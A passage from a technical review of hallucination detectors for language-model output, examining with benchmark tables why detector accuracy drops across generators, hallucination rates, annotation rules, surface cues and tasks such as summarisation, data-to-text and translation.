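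Testing detectors only on summaries where they disagree lowers their scores, even when the detectors are good. Suppose two detectors each judge 90 of 100 summaries correctly and make their mistakes on different ones. They disagree on the 20 summaries that one of them got wrong, and each is right on 10 of those. Each detector would therefore score 50% on the disagreements alone, compared with 90% on all 100 summaries.

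Selecting summaries on which detectors disagree lowers their measured accuracy less when there are more detectors, but the drop can still be large. If five detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their average accuracy on the summaries that split them three to two is 56%. FaithBench used a milder filter, since it kept some summaries on which all five detectors agreed. Detectors that were not used in the selection, such as MiniCheck, should lose less accuracy, but they probably make errors on many of the same cases.

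The articles were also unusual. Some came from a collection designed to trick models into hallucinating, for instance by putting two unrelated subjects side by side. One passage mentioned the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then the album *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

FaithBench is therefore a useful collection of difficult cases, but the 58% figure does not measure how much worse detectors perform on newer generators. Measuring that would require either older summaries selected in the same way or newer ones selected without using detectors.

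Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, come closer to the second option. They ran the same detectors on several labelled sets, including the newest group from AggreFact and the news summaries from RAGTruth, which were written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each detector was tested both on the whole summary at once and on a list of separate claims taken from it. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

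| Detector | What it checked | AggreFact (BART, PEGASUS, T5) | RAGTruth (early language models) | FaithBench (ten later models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| AlignScore-large | separate claims | 73.9 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| TrueTeacher | whole summary | 77.6 | 61.6 | 53.3 |
| TrueTeacher | separate claims | 71.8 | 56.5 | 59.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
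| MiniCheck, 7B version | separate claims | 74.3 | 73.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | separate claims | 75.9 | 75.7 | 65.3 |

The summaries in AggreFact come from small fine-tuned summarisers, and those in RAGTruth from large language models. Compared with AggreFact, MiniCheck lost almost nothing on RAGTruth and GPT-4o, judging whole summaries, gained almost 5 points, so the newer summaries were evidently not harder for every detector. But AlignScore lost 20 points and TrueTeacher lost 16, as we would expect if those two had transferred badly.

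For AlignScore, however, the drop shrinks to 6 points when it checks each claim separately. Most of its drop seems to have come from judging a whole summary at once, perhaps because language models write longer summaries. TrueTeacher's score dropped about as much either way, so length is a less likely explanation for its drop. The two datasets also differ in their articles and annotators, and nobody retrained either detector on RAGTruth-style summaries to see how much of the drop would disappear.

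Every detector that judged whole summaries did worse on FaithBench than on RAGTruth, and MiniCheck and GPT-4o both fell by more than 20 points. The choice of articles and summaries is a more likely cause than the generators, which can't be the whole reason because GPT-3.5 wrote summaries for both datasets.

Trained detectors may also partly fail to transfer. In Huang and Lane's word-level results, a detector trained on RAGTruth fell from an F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth summaries to 0.323 on FaithBench, below the prompted GPT-5-mini, which went from 0.541 to 0.387. But the datasets have different hallucination rates and labelling rules, and either could have contributed to these drops.

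### Giving the judge annotated summaries of the same article

Tamber and colleagues also introduced FaithJudge, a prompted judge that reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The judge had information that an ordinary detector lacks, so its improvement over 58% does not show that the problem of newer errors is solved.

FaithBench has ten summaries of every article. When FaithJudge assesses one of them, its prompt also contains the other nine, with human annotations of which spans are hallucinated, which parts of the source they relate to, and how serious each error is. These annotations are useful because different models often make errors about the same part of an article. For example, if an annotator has marked as hallucinated the claim that the song "Hourglass" is on James Taylor's album, that annotation can help FaithJudge detect the same error in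 another summary.

Each model's score with the annotations should be compared with its own score without them. Without annotations, o3-mini-high reached 68.8% with the best prompt, so the annotations added about 15 points. GPT-4o gained about 14 points, from 65.9% to 79.5%. The small Llama 3.1 8B did not improve (60.9% without annotations and 60.8% with them), so a judge apparently needs to be capable enough to use them.

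Even 68.8% is not directly comparable with Bao and colleagues' 58%, because Tamber and colleagues used an easier version of the task. They left out summaries that annotators had labelled "benign" (unsupported, but acceptable to a reader with ordinary knowledge) or "questionable" (open to dispute). The original test had counted benign summaries as clean and questionable ones as hallucinated.

Given labelled summaries of the same article, o3-mini-high flagged 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. This is accurate enough to help rank new models if they all summarise the same labelled articles. The method doesn't help with checking a summary of a new article, which has no labelled summaries yet.

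FaithJudge shows that labels can remain useful beyond the generators they came from. The nine annotated summaries were all written by models other than the one being evaluated, but they still helped the judge find that model's errors.

### When transfer between generators holds

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly by training a detector on one generator and applying it to others. Their task was mathematics, where there is no source document and a hallucination is a mistake in the reasoning, such as a wrong intermediate result.

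They built the detector in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics problems, twice each, without any instruction to make mistakes.
2. Four other language models marked the faulty passages. A weighted average of their marks gave each token (a word or part of a word) a score between 0 and 1.
3. A version of the language model Qwen3-8B learned to predict those scores from about 49,000 answers.

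GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test data. Human reviewers, helped by another language model, rated a sample of the mathematics and science labels 4.63 out of 5, but no one labelled the test set by hand.

The detector still performed well on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, two generators absent from its training data, but much worse on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Min and colleagues then trained a second version on data that also included mathematics answers from Gemini and programming answers from both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The table gives the F1, in per cent, for faulty tokens in answers that contain errors.

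| Test answers | Trained on GPT-4o-mini mathematics only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics (Math-500) | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics (Math-500) | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (CodeElo) | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code (CodeElo) | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | 27.6 | 56.8 |

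In mathematics, the detector's F1 fell 23 points when the generator changed from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini, and training on Gemini's answers recovered only 1 point. Very little of the drop was therefore a failure of transfer. Gemini's errors may be harder to find. They may also take up a smaller share of each answer, which would lower F1 by itself, or GPT-5 and o3 may have labelled them less reliably.

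The results on code were the opposite. The detector trained only on mathematics scored 49.4% and 41.3% on GPT-4o-mini's programs, and the mixture raised those scores by 24 and 29 points. The generator was unchanged, so the detector did poorly mainly because it had never seen code in training. The mixture helped even more when both the task and the generator changed (the last two rows).

Other experiments suggest that detectors transfer fairly well between generators. Lin and colleagues' detector of errors in peer reviews did about as well when an unfamiliar model inserted the errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes applied to another model's text typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their results on text by the model they were trained on. *Grounding Probes* (2026) combines one probe with a text-based detector and reports AUROCs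 between 0.858 and 0.934 across RAGTruth's six generators.

These experiments are not strong evidence about whether detectors get worse on newer generators, because the generators in each experiment were mostly released around the same time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all date from 2024. A detector that works on another model from the same year may fail on one released two years later.

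### Human labels for recent models

Testing whether detectors become less accurate on newer generators requires human labels on the output of current models, and these are scarce. The newest labels found in a search of research preprints up to December 2026 cover GPT-5, a model from 2025. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) took FaithBench's articles and older summaries, removed some unsuitable articles, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two annotators then labelled the resulting 2,044 sentences.

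Newer models did not always make fewer errors. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small newer model. A detector's users may well encounter more errors from a small new model than from a strong older one.

Ding and colleagues also gave a separate label to sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. For example, one article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, but only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can infer it from the article. About 16% of GPT-5's sentences were of this kind or otherwise ambiguous, more than twice as many as were clearly wrong. As generators improve, a detector's score may depend less on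 finding plain errors and more on whether the annotators counted such sentences as errors.

Even with the unclear sentences removed, the trained detectors did poorly:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unfaithful sentences found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 60.4 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 79.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 82.5 | 71.0 |

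GPT-5's lead suggests that the errors are detectable and that the trained detectors miss many of them because of their own limitations. Prompting a model is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 did no better than MiniCheck, though DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did far better. GPT-5 also had some advantages, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators prompted a second look at the labels, and it had written some of the summaries itself.

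These scores still don't separate the effect of newer generators from that of difficult articles, which the new dataset reuses from FaithBench. Ding and colleagues report one score per detector across all the summaries, so a detector that handled Claude 3.5 Sonnet well and GPT-5 badly could get the same score as one that did equally badly on both.

The human-labelled benchmarks published in 2026 use older text. Chen and colleagues collected answers from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024, and Huang and Lane assembled SHAM-Bench from existing datasets. The same search found no human-labelled test of detectors on the leading models of 2026, so how well detectors work on those models is unknown.

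Such a test would need a lot of labelling because the best models make so few clear errors. At GPT-5's rate of 6%, finding 500 unfaithful sentences would mean labelling more than 8,000 sentences, about four times as many as Ding and colleagues labelled across all their models. The number could be higher on ordinary articles, which are less likely to cause errors.

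## Hallucination rates, labelling rules and surface cues that differ between datasets

Datasets differ in how many of their texts contain errors, what their annotators counted as an error, and which superficial features happen to accompany errors. These differences can make a detector score badly on a new dataset even when the change of generator, task or subject has little to do with it. Any of them can change a detector's score, and each calls for a different remedy.

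### One detector, several F1 scores

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set of 1,000 responses, half of them hallucinated, it catches 400 hallucinated responses and raises 50 false alarms. Its precision is 89% and its F1 is 0.84. If only 50 of the 1,000 responses are hallucinated, the same detector catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms. Precision falls to 30% and F1 to 0.43, although the detector distinguishes hallucinated from clean responses equally well in both sets.

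For a hallucination rate π, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the relationship is

F1 = 2πr / [π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies it to this detector, whose balanced accuracy is 85% in every row. The last column gives the F1 of a useless detector that flags everything.

| Responses hallucinated | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
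| 20% | 67% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An F1 of 0.67 is therefore worthless on a balanced dataset and rather good on one with few errors.

A difference in hallucination rate can account for most of an apparent performance gap between real datasets. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. Its F1 was 0.342 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.664 on Dolly, a set of 100 annotated answers. About 18% of the RAGTruth test answers were hallucinated (calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy), against 44.5% in Dolly. At Dolly's hallucination rate, RAGTruth's recall and false positive rate would have given an F1 of about 0.65. The F1 scores differ by 32 points, but the balanced accuracies work out to 59% and 64%, a difference of about 5 points.

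Hallucination rates can vary as much within a dataset as between datasets. TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, contains 3,224 answers to questions from five older collections. The share of hallucinated answers was 14% for questions about COVID-19 and 50% for DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs. Among generators, it was 18% for the large commercial model and 43% for Mixtral 8x7B. Chen and colleagues wanted more errors for annotators to find, so they kept questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The overall rate of 35% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

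Differences in hallucination rate can also affect F1 comparisons within a dataset. Chen and colleagues report that every detector had a lower F1 on sources longer than 5,000 characters than on those shorter than 1,000. The F1 of a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.712 to 0.621. But 40% of the answers with short sources were hallucinated, against 28% of those with long ones. If Claude's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their overall values, that difference alone would have lowered its F1 by about 0.09, which is the whole drop. The F1 of a Mistral-7B language model that they fine-tuned as a detector fell by 0.22, and the same calculation accounts for only about 0.09 of that. Long sources probably were harder for this detector, perhaps because Chen and colleagues had to leave the longest 16% of examples out of its training data.

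### Correcting a score for a new rate

A change in rate also affects the meaning of a single score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response x is hallucinated are

p(hallucinated given x) / p(clean given x) = [p(x given hallucinated) / p(x given clean)] × [p(hallucinated) / p(clean)]

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the response itself points to a hallucination. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the hallucination rate. If the first factor stays the same when the detector moves to new data, only the prior odds need replacing:

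new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose 96% of a detector's training responses were hallucinated, as can happen when researchers deliberately provoke errors, and the rate in use is 20%. The detector scores a response at 0.90.

1. The score corresponds to odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9.
2. The old prior odds were 0.96/0.04 = 24, and the new ones are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
3. The new odds are 9 × 0.25/24 = 0.094.
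4. The corrected probability is 0.094/1.094, or about 0.09.

In the training data, 96% of responses were hallucinated, so a score of 0.90 meant that a response looked less likely than average to be hallucinated. A corrected probability of 0.5 requires an original score of 0.99, so anyone who kept the default threshold would flag many clean responses.

The correction is valid only if p(x given y) is unchanged, meaning that both hallucinated and clean responses look the way they did in training. In the earlier example, a phrase appears in 20% of hallucinated responses and 2% of clean ones. If only the hallucination rate changes, falling to 2%, the correction gives the right probability that a response with the phrase is hallucinated, 17%. But if the new generator also uses the phrase in 10% of its clean responses, the phrase doubles the odds of hallucination instead of multiplying them by 10.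 The true probability is then about 4%, so the corrected score is still four times too high.

The correction also requires a calibrated original score and a roughly accurate estimate of the new rate. If the score is calibrated, about 90% of the responses scored 0.90 in the old setting were hallucinated. Many detectors rank responses well but produce scores that aren't calibrated. Estimating the new rate takes separate work, and errors in it change the result. In the example, a true rate of 40% instead of 20% would make the corrected probability 0.20.

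The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same and errors are no easier to find. It also doesn't restore the F1 of 0.84 to the detector that catches 80% of errors. At a hallucination rate of 5%, seven in ten of that detector's flags are false alarms, even if its confidence scores are well calibrated. Whether those flags are worth checking depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time spent reading a clean response.

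### Thresholds that move for other reasons

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another even when different hallucination rates aren't the cause. In Tang and colleagues' AggreFact experiments, where a high score meant "supported", the average best threshold was higher on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum for every detector, with summaries from both old and new systems.

The thresholds were lower on XSum, but the hallucination rate is unlikely to be the reason. Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, and the best threshold for that metric does not change if only the rate changes. Correcting for the rate would raise the threshold on XSum, because XSum has more errors and a detector should therefore require more evidence before accepting a summary.

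Tang and colleagues' explanation is that XSum summaries reword their articles more freely, so even the faithful ones get low scores. CNN/Daily Mail summaries are more literal, so a small departure from the article may already signal an error. For example, a detector might typically give faithful summaries 0.9 and unfaithful ones 0.7 on CNN/Daily Mail, but 0.5 and 0.2 on XSum. A threshold of 0.8 would then separate the two kinds on CNN/Daily Mail but reject both on XSum, while a threshold of 0.35 would separate them on XSum but accept both on CNN/Daily Mail. No single threshold works for both datasets, even though the detector ranks faithful summaries above unfaithful ones within each.

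Long documents produce shifts at least as large. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, scored each summary sentence against the most similar passages in its source. MiniCheck's average score was between 0.47 and 0.60 for summaries of court judgments, but only between 0.11 and 0.19 for expert-written summaries of science-fiction stories, even though the experts are very unlikely to have invented most of what they wrote. AlignScore's average for the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each retrieved sentence came with two neighbours on either side, so changing a retrieval setting can move typical scores across a threshold of 0.5.

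Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the test data. Chen and colleagues did this for SelfCheckGPT and their fine-tuned detector because the validation and test sets had different hallucination rates, and they acknowledge that the resulting F1 scores may overstate performance. A user without labels can't do this. Huang and Lane saw detectors both over-flag and under-flag across the tasks in SHAM-Bench.

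### What annotators count as an error

A detector that gets every decision right by the standard of its training data can still do badly on a dataset whose annotators followed different rules.

The annotation guide for TRIVIA+ shows how fine labelling distinctions can be. If an article says that a company will "pick, pack, ship" products, an answer saying that it handles fulfilment logistics is supported, because annotators may accept paraphrases and conclusions that follow from the text. They may also look up general terms, but they may not use outside knowledge about particular people, events or dates. One answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. The article quoted Docter but did not give his job title, so the correct label was "not mentioned", which counts as unfaithful.

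Other projects have different categories for a detail that is true but missing from the source. Judging by each project's list of categories, Docter's job title would most likely receive the labels below.

| Dataset | What annotators labelled | Likely label for the job title |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith (Maynez and colleagues) | spans | extrinsic error |
| FRANK | sentences | "out of article" error |
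| Cao and colleagues | names, dates and other entities | factual hallucination |
| CLIFF | words | world knowledge |
| TRIVIA+ | sentences | not mentioned |

The builders of a benchmark with only two labels must decide whether to count "factual hallucination" and "world knowledge" as errors, and they can reasonably disagree, so the same human annotations can produce different test labels. Annotators for the Polytope dataset marked problems such as omissions and duplications as well as inaccuracies. Tang and colleagues took this data from an earlier benchmark but changed how the annotations were converted to labels. They counted a summary as consistent if it had no inaccuracies, even if it had other problems, since a missing or repeated sentence doesn't make a summary false.

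Such choices can decide a detector's score. Ding and colleagues report that 6% of GPT-5's sentences are clearly unfaithful and 16% are unclear. A detector that flagged exactly the 6% would have perfect precision under a stricter rule that counts all 22% as errors, but its recall would be 27% and its F1 0.43. A second detector that flagged all 22% would also get an F1 of 0.43 if only the 6% counted. Each would score 1.0 under its own rule, and changing the threshold might not fix either one, because the detectors differ in the kinds of sentence they flag.

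The rule for combining sentence labels also affects the hallucination rate. In TRIVIA+, as in the library example, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. A generator that writes longer answers therefore has a higher hallucination rate even if its sentences are just as reliable. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of error, 5% of one-sentence answers contain an error, compared with about 40% of ten-sentence answers.

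Some summaries in AggreFact appear in more than one of its nine source datasets, so their labels can be compared directly. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with opposite labels, 98 of them in conflicts between FRANK and XSumFaith and the other two between FRANK and SummEval. Crowdworkers judged sentences for FRANK, while trained annotators marked spans for XSumFaith. The trained annotators agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which shows that a team can apply its rule consistently and still contradict another team.

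Tang and colleagues settled the 100 conflicts by relabelling the summaries themselves, which was possible only because the datasets contained the same texts. When two datasets contain different texts, their annotators may disagree just as often without anyone noticing, and the disagreement shows up as poor transfer.

The proportions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors differ greatly between the FRANK and XSumFaith annotations of the same XSum summaries, partly because their error categories don't match exactly. A detector trained to identify the type of error will therefore transfer less well than one that only detects whether there is an error.

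### When the labels are wrong

Some labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds. After training, a single annotator's labels were right about 77% of the time, and labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. The researchers collected up to six labels per sentence and took the majority. Agreement among three annotators was still only moderate (kappa of 0.46).

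Four noisy versions of the TRIVIA+ labels were created to test how much wrong labels matter. One uses verdicts from a prompted language model, about a quarter of which are wrong. In each of the other three, 15% of labels are wrong. The wrong labels come from annotators who disagreed with the final decision in one version, from individual dissenting labels chosen at random in another, and from random flips in the third. The table gives the F1 of four unchanged detectors scored against each set of labels.

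| Answer key | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Prompted judge | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Language model's verdicts | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

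The largest distortion is a 24-point gain for the judge with three examples when a language model supplies the labels. That model seems to be the same judge without the examples, since it used the same prompt and had the same accuracy, 74.9%. The two make the same mistakes, which are then counted as correct. The fine-tuned detector gains less than 5 points, so the gap between it and the judge with three examples grows from 3 points on the clean labels to 22 on the model's labels.

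Flipping labels at random, by contrast, lowered every score. Mistakes by real annotators had a smaller effect, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these mistakes fall on borderline cases where the detectors were often wrong anyway.

Noise in the *training* labels did much less harm. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and the kind of noise made little difference. Adding a few wrongly labelled examples to the judge's prompt lowered its score by less than 1 point. Developers may therefore lose only a little accuracy by training on a language model's labels, but if they also test on those labels, they can badly misjudge how well the detector transfers.

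### Surface features that predict the label

A detector can also score well without checking claims if the errors in a dataset tend to share an easily recognised feature. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on several datasets and tested it on held-out data from each. On HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 was prompted to write wrong answers, the fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.996, compared with 0.825 for the prompted judge. On RAGTruth's natural errors it scored 0.671 against the judge's 0.617, and on TRIVIA+ it scored slightly below the judge. The near-perfect score probably reflects the style of the deliberately wrong answers, since a plot of the texts made with a general language model already separates HaluEval's two classes fairly well. In the other datasets, the classes overlap.

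Even when the errors in a dataset are natural, the hallucination rate can create a cue if it differs between the dataset's sources. In TRIVIA+, a classifier that knew only which of the five question collections each answer came from could rank the answers by their collection's hallucination rate, from DROP (highest) to COVID-19 (lowest). We calculate from those rates that this ranking would give an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the fine-tuned detector. Nobody has shown that the detector used this shortcut, but the style of the questions makes it available, much as a classifier could exploit the type of task in a mixed dataset. The shortcut would not help in a new setting where all the questions are of one kind.

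Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how far such features go in summarisation. They trained a small neural network on human labels, but gave it only a handful of measurements:

- how many word pairs and named entities the summary shares with the source
- how similar each summary sentence is to the closest source sentence
- what proportion of the summary's words and sentences are new
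- how much shorter the summary is than the source

None of these can show that a claim is true to its source. On datasets absent from its training, the network still did about as well as some purpose-built detectors. Its AUROC on query-focused summaries was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for QuestEval, 0.84 for SummaC-Conv and 0.86 for UniEval, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text. On dialogue summaries it reached 0.64, ahead of QuestEval (0.58) and SummaC-Conv (0.53). AlignScore was clearly better on both, with 0.91 and 0.74.

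A second network learned to predict the *detectors' scores* from the same measurements, and its predictions correlated with the real scores at between 0.41 and 0.66. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that this doesn't prove the detectors rely on such features, because a detector that checked every claim properly would also tend to give low scores to summaries full of new words.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* uses a shallow classifier to sort test examples into easy cases, where surface features are enough to get the right answer, and hard cases, which need closer reading. All the detectors did substantially worse on the hard cases. A high average on a benchmark may therefore depend on its easy cases, and a dataset with fewer of them will produce a lower score. The drop alone is weaker evidence that detectors use shortcuts, because examples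 that mislead a word-overlap classifier may be difficult for anyone, and choosing them by its mistakes can lower other detectors' scores too, as in FaithBench.

### Harmless edits and factual corrections

Editing a summary while leaving its source unchanged gives better evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace compared two kinds of edits to summaries that contained errors. People corrected the errors with as few changes as possible, which should raise the score. GPT-4 made edits that left the errors in place, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms and shuffling sentences. These edits should not change the score.

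MiniCheck, AlignScore and a prompted GPT-4 responded most strongly to the corrections. SummaC-Conv and UniEval responded more to harmless edits than to corrections, and QuestEval's average score did not change when the errors were removed. For most detectors, adding an accurate but irrelevant sentence from the source raised the score at least as much as a correction did, even though the original error was still there.

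Negation had the opposite effect, lowering scores across all the detectors, including the prompted GPT-4. For example, one edit changed a statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author "did not realize" it wasn't, which means practically the same thing. Some of GPT-4's rewrites may have introduced real errors, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

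They then looked for phrases that raise scores by themselves, searching each detector's highest-rated summaries for unusually common word pairs. They found "the document" and "document discusses". When submitted as a summary, the fragment "the document discusses" scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and so did a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate. Appending such a phrase to a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors.

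Individual cases can be far more dramatic. These are examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked out, so they are not typical:

| Detector | Original summary | Score before | Score with the phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
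| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as 'structural memory.' | 0.005 | 0.49 |

Some generators habitually open with "The document discusses", though few will add such phrases to deceive a detector. A detector could then rate one generator above another because of its writing style.

### Why a cue stops working

A cue's value depends on how often it occurs in hallucinated and in clean text, and both frequencies vary between datasets. For example, a crude detector might flag any sentence containing an important word that isn't in the source. The figures for this example are invented.

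| Dataset | Errors with a new word | Clean sentences with a new word | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that copy the source closely | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Summaries that paraphrase freely | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| Free paraphrases, with errors that wrongly combine the source's own words | 30% | 60% | 35% |

A new word multiplies the odds of an error by 6 in the first dataset, barely changes them in the second, and halves them in the third, so the detector does worse than chance there. Correcting for the hallucination rate would not help in the second or third dataset, because p(x given y) has changed.

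Real detectors show a milder form of this pattern. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them on 11 datasets and found a bias against heavily paraphrased text and against text that draws on distant parts of the source. The detectors also gave conflicting results and often gave wrong estimates of a generator's accuracy. In Mujahid and colleagues' experiments, the same kinds of harmless edit had different effects in different fields. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is given its source. Nearly all the edits lowered its scores on court judgments, but its scores on science fiction and scientific papers were fairly stable. AlignScore also had its largest drops on legal text. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed under most edits in any field, though it still handled equivalent negations poorly, especially in the legal summaries.

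The prompted judge was the most robust detector in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, but it also relied on a shortcut. A GPT model gave broadly similar scores with and without the source, which suggests that its scores partly reflected whether the claims were true. When given sources altered to contradict well-known facts, GPT models often relied on what they had learned in training. This does little harm on ordinary news and encyclopedia articles, where the source usually supports true claims, but it causes errors when the source is a novel, a mistaken report or a document with information newer than the judge's training data.

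## Moving a detector from one task to another

A change of task can alter the form of the source, the length of the response, the rules for what counts as support and the usual errors, all at once. Suppose that a business directory holds this record for the café in the Harbour Street library:

> Outdoor seating: null. Wi-Fi: free. Reservations: false.

A language model turns the record into a sentence:

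> The café has free Wi-Fi but no outdoor seating, and it doesn't take reservations.

The value "false" supports the statement about reservations. The value "null" means that the directory has no information, so the statement about outdoor seating is unsupported. Language models often treat the two values alike, and *RAGTruth* labels the resulting unsupported statements as hallucinations. Training a detector only on news articles gives it no examples of this rule.

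Researchers call this task data-to-text. In another task, question answering from supplied passages, a common error is adding helpful advice that the passages don't contain. When one user asked how to reset a phone, the model followed the passages at first, then told the user to pick "wipe data/factory reset" from a recovery menu, an item that none of the passages mentions.

In translation, annotators have to separate hallucinations from clumsy wording. An older system rendered a Chinese patent's "attachment socket" as "attached plug" and its "lift-off ramps" as "uphill slopes". GPT-5-mini marked 24 words of that translation as hallucinated, while the annotators marked two. In biography writing and open questions, the generator has no source, so someone has to find evidence before a detector can check anything. To check code, a detector has to work out what the program does. Min and colleagues'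 detector did this poorly until its training included code.

In *RAGTruth*, the same six models wrote all the responses, but hallucination rates varied by task: 69% of the data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 29% of the answers and 30% of the summaries. Errors clustered towards the end of answers and summaries, but in data-to-text responses they were more common in the first half, where models described the attributes of a business. Such differences can inflate a score that pools several tasks. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), a rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71 on responses by Llama 2 7B. Some researchers leave data-to-text out, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026)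 did because records are unlike natural text.

### Five detectors on six tasks

The broadest comparison across tasks is SHAM-Bench, for which Huang and Lane converted nine sets of human span annotations to one format. It has 6,461 test examples.

| Task | What the detector receives as the source | Examples | Words per response | Words hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | an article or passage | 3,640 | 63 | 29.4% |
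| Questions with passages | retrieved web passages | 875 | 132 | 4.1% |
| Data-to-text | a structured record and customer reviews | 900 | 182 | 4.0% |
| Open questions | evidence that GPT-5 retrieved later | 415 | 192 | 21.0% |
| Biographies | evidence that GPT-5 retrieved later | 152 | 182 | 22.7% |
| Translation | a reference translation | 479 | 28 | 13.6% |

Huang and Lane tested seven methods. Two of them, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge whole sentences, and the other five mark words:

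- LettuceDetect, from Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, is a small network called ModernBERT, trained on RAGTruth to label each token of a response.
- The RAGTruth-trained model is Llama 2 13B, which learned from the same dataset to write out the unsupported spans.
- The PsiloQA detector is another ModernBERT, trained on the English part of PsiloQA's elicited errors.
- FAVA is Llama 2 7B, trained on errors inserted into passages based on Wikipedia.
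- GPT-5-mini had only a prompt, and reasoned before it answered.

The table gives the average word-level F1. The overall score is the plain average of the six tasks.

| Detector | Overall | Summaries | Questions with passages | Data-to-text | Open questions | Biographies | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.359 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.541 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.382 |
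| RAGTruth-trained | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.398 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.376 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.319 | 0.244 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.435 |

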